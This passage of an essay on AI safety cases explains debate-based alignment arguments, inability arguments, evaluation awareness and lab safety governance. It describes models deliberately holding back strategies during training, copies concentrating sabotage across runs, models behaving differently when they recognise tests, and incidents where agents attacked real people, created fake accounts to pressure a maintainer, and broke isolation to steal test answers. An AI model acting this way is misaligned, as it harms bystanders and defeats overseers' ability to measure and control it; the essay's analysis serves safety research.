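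| At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation, and experts' analysis of possible attacks | The number of bad actions that sabotage would take | How to design safe settings; how far honest answers lead to safe actions |

Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes in their diagram blank. One is for evidence that exploration hacking, explained below, is the main way the training could fail, a claim they call mostly a hunch. The other is for evidence that small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the outcome. The largest gap is in another box, which contains the words "exploration guarantees", although nobody knows how to produce such guarantees. As with the Nimrod's hazard log, a reader can't tell from the entry alone that the evidence is missing.

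### A model that avoids a better strategy

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might avoid using a counterargument that exposes a certain kind of faked result during training, so that it can fake such results later. Even if the debater used the counterargument once in a million debates, there would be less than a 10% chance of it appearing in a training run of 100,000 debates.

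Reward stops rising when training has succeeded, but also when a model is withholding some of its ability. By the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in *Assurance 2.0*, a flat reward curve, the obvious evidence of success, is therefore almost no evidence against the second possibility.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get better evidence:

- Hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further to beat it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back strong strategies.
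- Take many answers from a model that the developers trust and keep the best. This gives a minimum for what the new model should be able to achieve.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Build small models that hold back on purpose, and test whether the proposed countermeasures work on them.

The prover and the estimator come from the same system, so both might hold back. A trusted model is probably weaker and may never find the strategy that a superhuman model is hiding. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new ways to examine what happens inside a model.

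Writing the argument made this problem more precise. Scheming is hard to define and harder to test for. Whether a model is passing up reward is a narrower question, and the answer can be measured. But showing that a model isn't passing up reward is useful only if the reward is right. If the judges reward persuasive falsehoods, a model that explores thoroughly will find more of them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

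The claim about wrong answers has a problem that researchers already knew about from experiments with people. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there is one. Under older rules, the honest debater can't win because it can't point to a specific flaw.

Probabilities could let the estimator express doubt about an answer without locating the flaw in the prover's argument. In a simplified example, the prover defends a false answer with 1,000 sub-claims, one of which is wrong. The estimator can't find the wrong one, but it can give each sub-claim a probability of 99.9%. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

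With 99.99% for each sub-claim, however, the chance would be about 90%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of these figures over the other, yet the choice reverses the result. The argument therefore needs stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. When a question doesn't meet this condition, prover-estimator debate gives no answer. Giving no answer is safe, but the system is useless if most research questions are like this, which is why one of the two blank boxes matters.

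There are other reasons to doubt that good debaters would be right. An experienced researcher may know from many past projects that an experiment will fail without being able to prove it step by step, and a model with similar knowledge could lose a debate while being right. A prover could also use the same word in different senses in two branches that no judge sees together. Human judges also make systematic mistakes. Random errors should average out during training, but if judges share a bias, the model learns to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgements will be one of the hardest parts.

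The experiments so far offer limited support. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. This benefit had not carried over to settings where the debaters were more capable than the judges but had the same information, which is closer to the situation the safety case describes.

### Why a low error rate may not be enough

To keep the model honest after training, the developers would continue to run debates about its actions and retrain it on the results. This works only where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Leaving out constant factors, the average loss per decision is at most about

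*ρk*/√*T* + *ρε*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, *T* is the total number of decisions, and *ε* is the error rate that debate cannot remove.

Suppose one decision can cost at most $100, retraining happens every 50 decisions, and the error rate is 1%. After a million decisions, the first term is $5 and the second is $1. After a hundred million, the first has fallen to $0.50, but the second is still $1. More training on daily work can't reduce the second term, because the judges don't notice the errors that cause it. If one decision could cost a billion dollars, the second term would be $10 million per decision, and the limit would be useless.

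The harm from sabotage is harder to quantify, so Buhl and colleagues count bad actions instead. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, estimate how many bad actions it would take to produce a convincing false paper, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run. A separate process also checks the finished paper, and developers use the paper only if it passes all of several debates.

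The counting step has to consider how bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose each run contains 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions in the same run. The average is then one bad action per run. If the errors fall at random, the chance of ten or more in the same run is about 1 in 9 million. But a model that concentrated the 100 bad actions expected over 100 runs into ten of those runs could sabotage ten papers without exceeding the average rate.

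Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre between runs to prevent the runs from coordinating, but they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The copies wouldn't need to coordinate if each one decided at random to sabotage one run in ten. A developer would therefore have to show that errors are limited within each run, which a low average error rate does not establish.

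### Progress since the debate sketch

The sketch changed what its writers worked on by becoming the basis of the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. Buhl and colleagues say that writing it clarified their thinking and gave them new research ideas. These effects are more direct than those documented for most of the earlier cases, though the same group wrote the sketch and the agenda. Researchers had already described exploration hacking and unfindable flaws, so the sketch mainly showed where these problems would break a complete argument.

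*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in June 2025, introduces the new debate rules and proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the question is stable. This proof fills a placeholder in the sketch, but evidence for stability is still missing. In February 2026 UK AISI announced funding for 60 alignment research projects, but no published method appears to provide the exploration guarantee on which the argument depends.

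### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

A much simpler argument is available for weaker models. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Researchers call this an inability argument. The template, drawn in CAE notation, has four parts, shown here with an invented example:

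1. Describe a way the model could cause harm. A person with little training uses it to break into a water company's network.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the attack, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice network.
3. Fix the test conditions, including which tools the model gets, how long it may run, and whether a person helps.
4. Connect the results to the claim. The model failed every task, and the tasks are easier than the real attack, so it could not carry out the attack.

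Unlike the debate sketch, this safety case needs only tests that a laboratory can already run, not unfinished theory. But the evidence can go out of date, because a model's failure on a test shows only that it could not do the task with the tools and time it had. The same model may succeed with better tools, and the next model may succeed too. By contrast, a test showing that a brake works stays valid as long as the brake stays the same.

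A safety case can also become outdated quickly as a model improves. Suppose a model must complete all ten steps of an attack. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the attack 35% of the time. Even the weaker model can be dangerous if an attacker can try many times, because 1,000 independent attempts give about a 62% chance of at least one success.

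In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make this argument for an unreleased model called Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines these as the ability to attack well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a whole cyberattack alone (凤凰网, *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变*, 2026). OpenAI no longer had evidence that Astra lacked these capabilities, though it had not established that Astra had them, so it needed a different argument based on safeguards.

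### Tests that the model recognises

Any argument based on tests assumes that the model behaves the same way outside them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it treats the situation as unreal.

An accident at UK AISI provided some evidence on this. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents being tested had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters for the evaluation. AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports that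 no harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Neither a mistaken belief that the target was fictional nor ignorance of the harm explains this behaviour well. A developer who had relied on the model's answers to ethical questions would have had evidence that it could recognise harm, but not that it would avoid causing it.

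Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from the attack rate alone whether they are safer or recognised the replay.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only (1 − *r*)*n* of *n* tests tell the developer anything about its ordinary behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, *n* clean tests support only a claim that its failure rate is below

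3/((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 90% of tests (*r* = 90%), 3,000 clean tests count as 300, so they support a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, they support no limit. The developer also has to estimate *r*, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, its evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A safety case that dismisses bad behaviour because "the model knew it was a test" therefore needs the further claim that the model will never mistake real work for a test.

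### The missing account of a model's internals

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. One of its aims is to let developers read a model's goals directly, so that they depend less on its behaviour in tests. The strongest safety argument it could support is that researchers have explained all of the model's internal calculations and found none that serve a harmful goal.

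Such an argument needs a nearly complete explanation, because the dangerous part may be small. Suppose a harmful mechanism becomes active on one input in 10,000. An explanation that correctly predicts the model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs is wrong on ten in every 10,000, so it could miss ten such mechanisms. High average accuracy therefore does little to rule out rare behaviour.

Researchers are moving away from that goal. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in his December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neel Nanda described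 a similar change in his own team's aims in an earlier talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises evaluations, which suggests that even partial tools may help with the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

In a safety case, this kind of monitor could support a modest claim, such as that it catches a certain share of known kinds of bad plans, but not the claim that the model has no bad plans. The debate sketch needs a claim between these two in strength, because its exploration guarantee doesn't require a full account of the model.

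Developers also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this evidence can deteriorate too. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how well people can monitor this reasoning in Astra-class models. For each new model, developers have to retest any claim that a monitor would notice a harmful plan.

### How OpenAI uses safety cases

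In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, not only before release. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each increase in capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

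According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, the guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard. Developers have to reduce the chance that training teaches bad behaviour, for example by finding tasks that a model can cheat on. They also have to confine the model and monitor it. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

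Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The dissent report is similar to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

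The last rule is the most useful for finding gaps because it connects a claim to an action. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, nobody had to reopen the safety case. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and wants the model to succeed, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator had no stake in the UK EPR's success.

A dissent report also depends on staff feeling free to write one. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter, the three say that communications about the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).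 The three dispute OpenAI's account.

In November the company set out a sequence of reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The claims change along the way:

| Stage | Main concern | Examples of what the argument must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Containment | The model can't reach the internet, and operators can stop it |
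| Use by staff | Alignment and monitoring | It behaves well on real work, and somebody notices if it doesn't |
| Release | Misuse and misalignment on a large scale | Safeguards hold up against millions of users, some of them hostile |

The examples in the last column are illustrative, but OpenAI has published some specific measures for research. It trains frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the barriers with its strongest models, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35-second limit is a good example of a claim that engineers can test. But the time is counted from the order, so the argument also needs a claim about how quickly people or monitors notice a problem.

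The sequence resembles the preliminary, interim and operational safety cases in the British defence standard that Kelly cites. Unlike an aircraft that exists only as a design, a frontier model can do damage before its developers have finished training it, so the preliminary case already needs its own evidence.

### What other laboratories publish

Most leading developers publish a policy that states which capabilities would be dangerous and what they would do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. They are promises about future decisions. Far fewer safety cases, which are arguments about particular systems, have been published.

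Google DeepMind has referred to safety cases most explicitly. Its 2025 policy required a governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that crossed certain thresholds, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*. It also published the argument, discussed earlier, that its models can't scheme effectively. Anthropic's policy at the time required the chief executive, a designated safety officer and the board to sign off on a report on the model's capabilities.

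Developers can weaken these commitments. In November 2026, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that critics objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute asks Meta and at least one other company to make their thresholds measurable.

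### Whether a gap has changed anyone's plans

OpenAI comes closest to a public example. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the critical level. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when OpenAI could not show that Astra was below that level, it paused some of the work and delayed wider release. OpenAI treated the missing evidence as a reason to pause without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which the MOD did not do with the open hazard on the Nimrod.

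On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Meanwhile, 凤凰网 reported, the company used smaller runs to observe the models, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. This changed the training plan so that gathering evidence came before the work that depended on it.

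It is weaker evidence that writing a safety case caused the change. During internal tests, several OpenAI models had already broken out of isolation, entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and taken the test answers from a database. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both this incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The break-in would have been a good reason to pause even without a structured argument. OpenAI also published its guidelines for training safety cases only in late September, during another pause that it began after a research model gained limited internet access.

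The pauses ended, and by December 2026 a later version of Astra was publicly available. No laboratory appears to have published a safety case and said that it changed a training run or a release because it could not support a claim in that case. OpenAI's reviews could lead to such a decision, but outsiders would learn of it only if the company disclosed both the delay and the unsupported claim.

### Borrowed credibility

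*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that research on alignment safety cases borrows the name and basic idea of the method but departs from established practice. It mainly criticizes researchers for presenting these cases as justifications after development, when engineers should use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Because people associate safety cases with reactors and aircraft, the name may also make a sketch that lacks its most important evidence seem more credible, and lead people to trust the system more.

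People who write safety case sketches reply that they clearly label them as sketches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an earlier paper that illustrates an inability argument, states that a case with the same structure might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems. Buhl and colleagues leave boxes blank and describe their main gaps at length. They also chose the training method to fit the argument before the system existed, so the complaint about late justification applies more to inability arguments than to theirs.

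The labels don't help an investor or a minister who hasn't read the document and hears only that a company "has a safety case". The risk of misleading people is small when AISI publishes a sketch, because AISI has no model to sell and has an obvious reason to publicise unsolved problems. The risk is greater when a company is about to release a model. If the company uses the term in public, it should also publish the undeveloped claims and name whoever decided to go ahead without the evidence.
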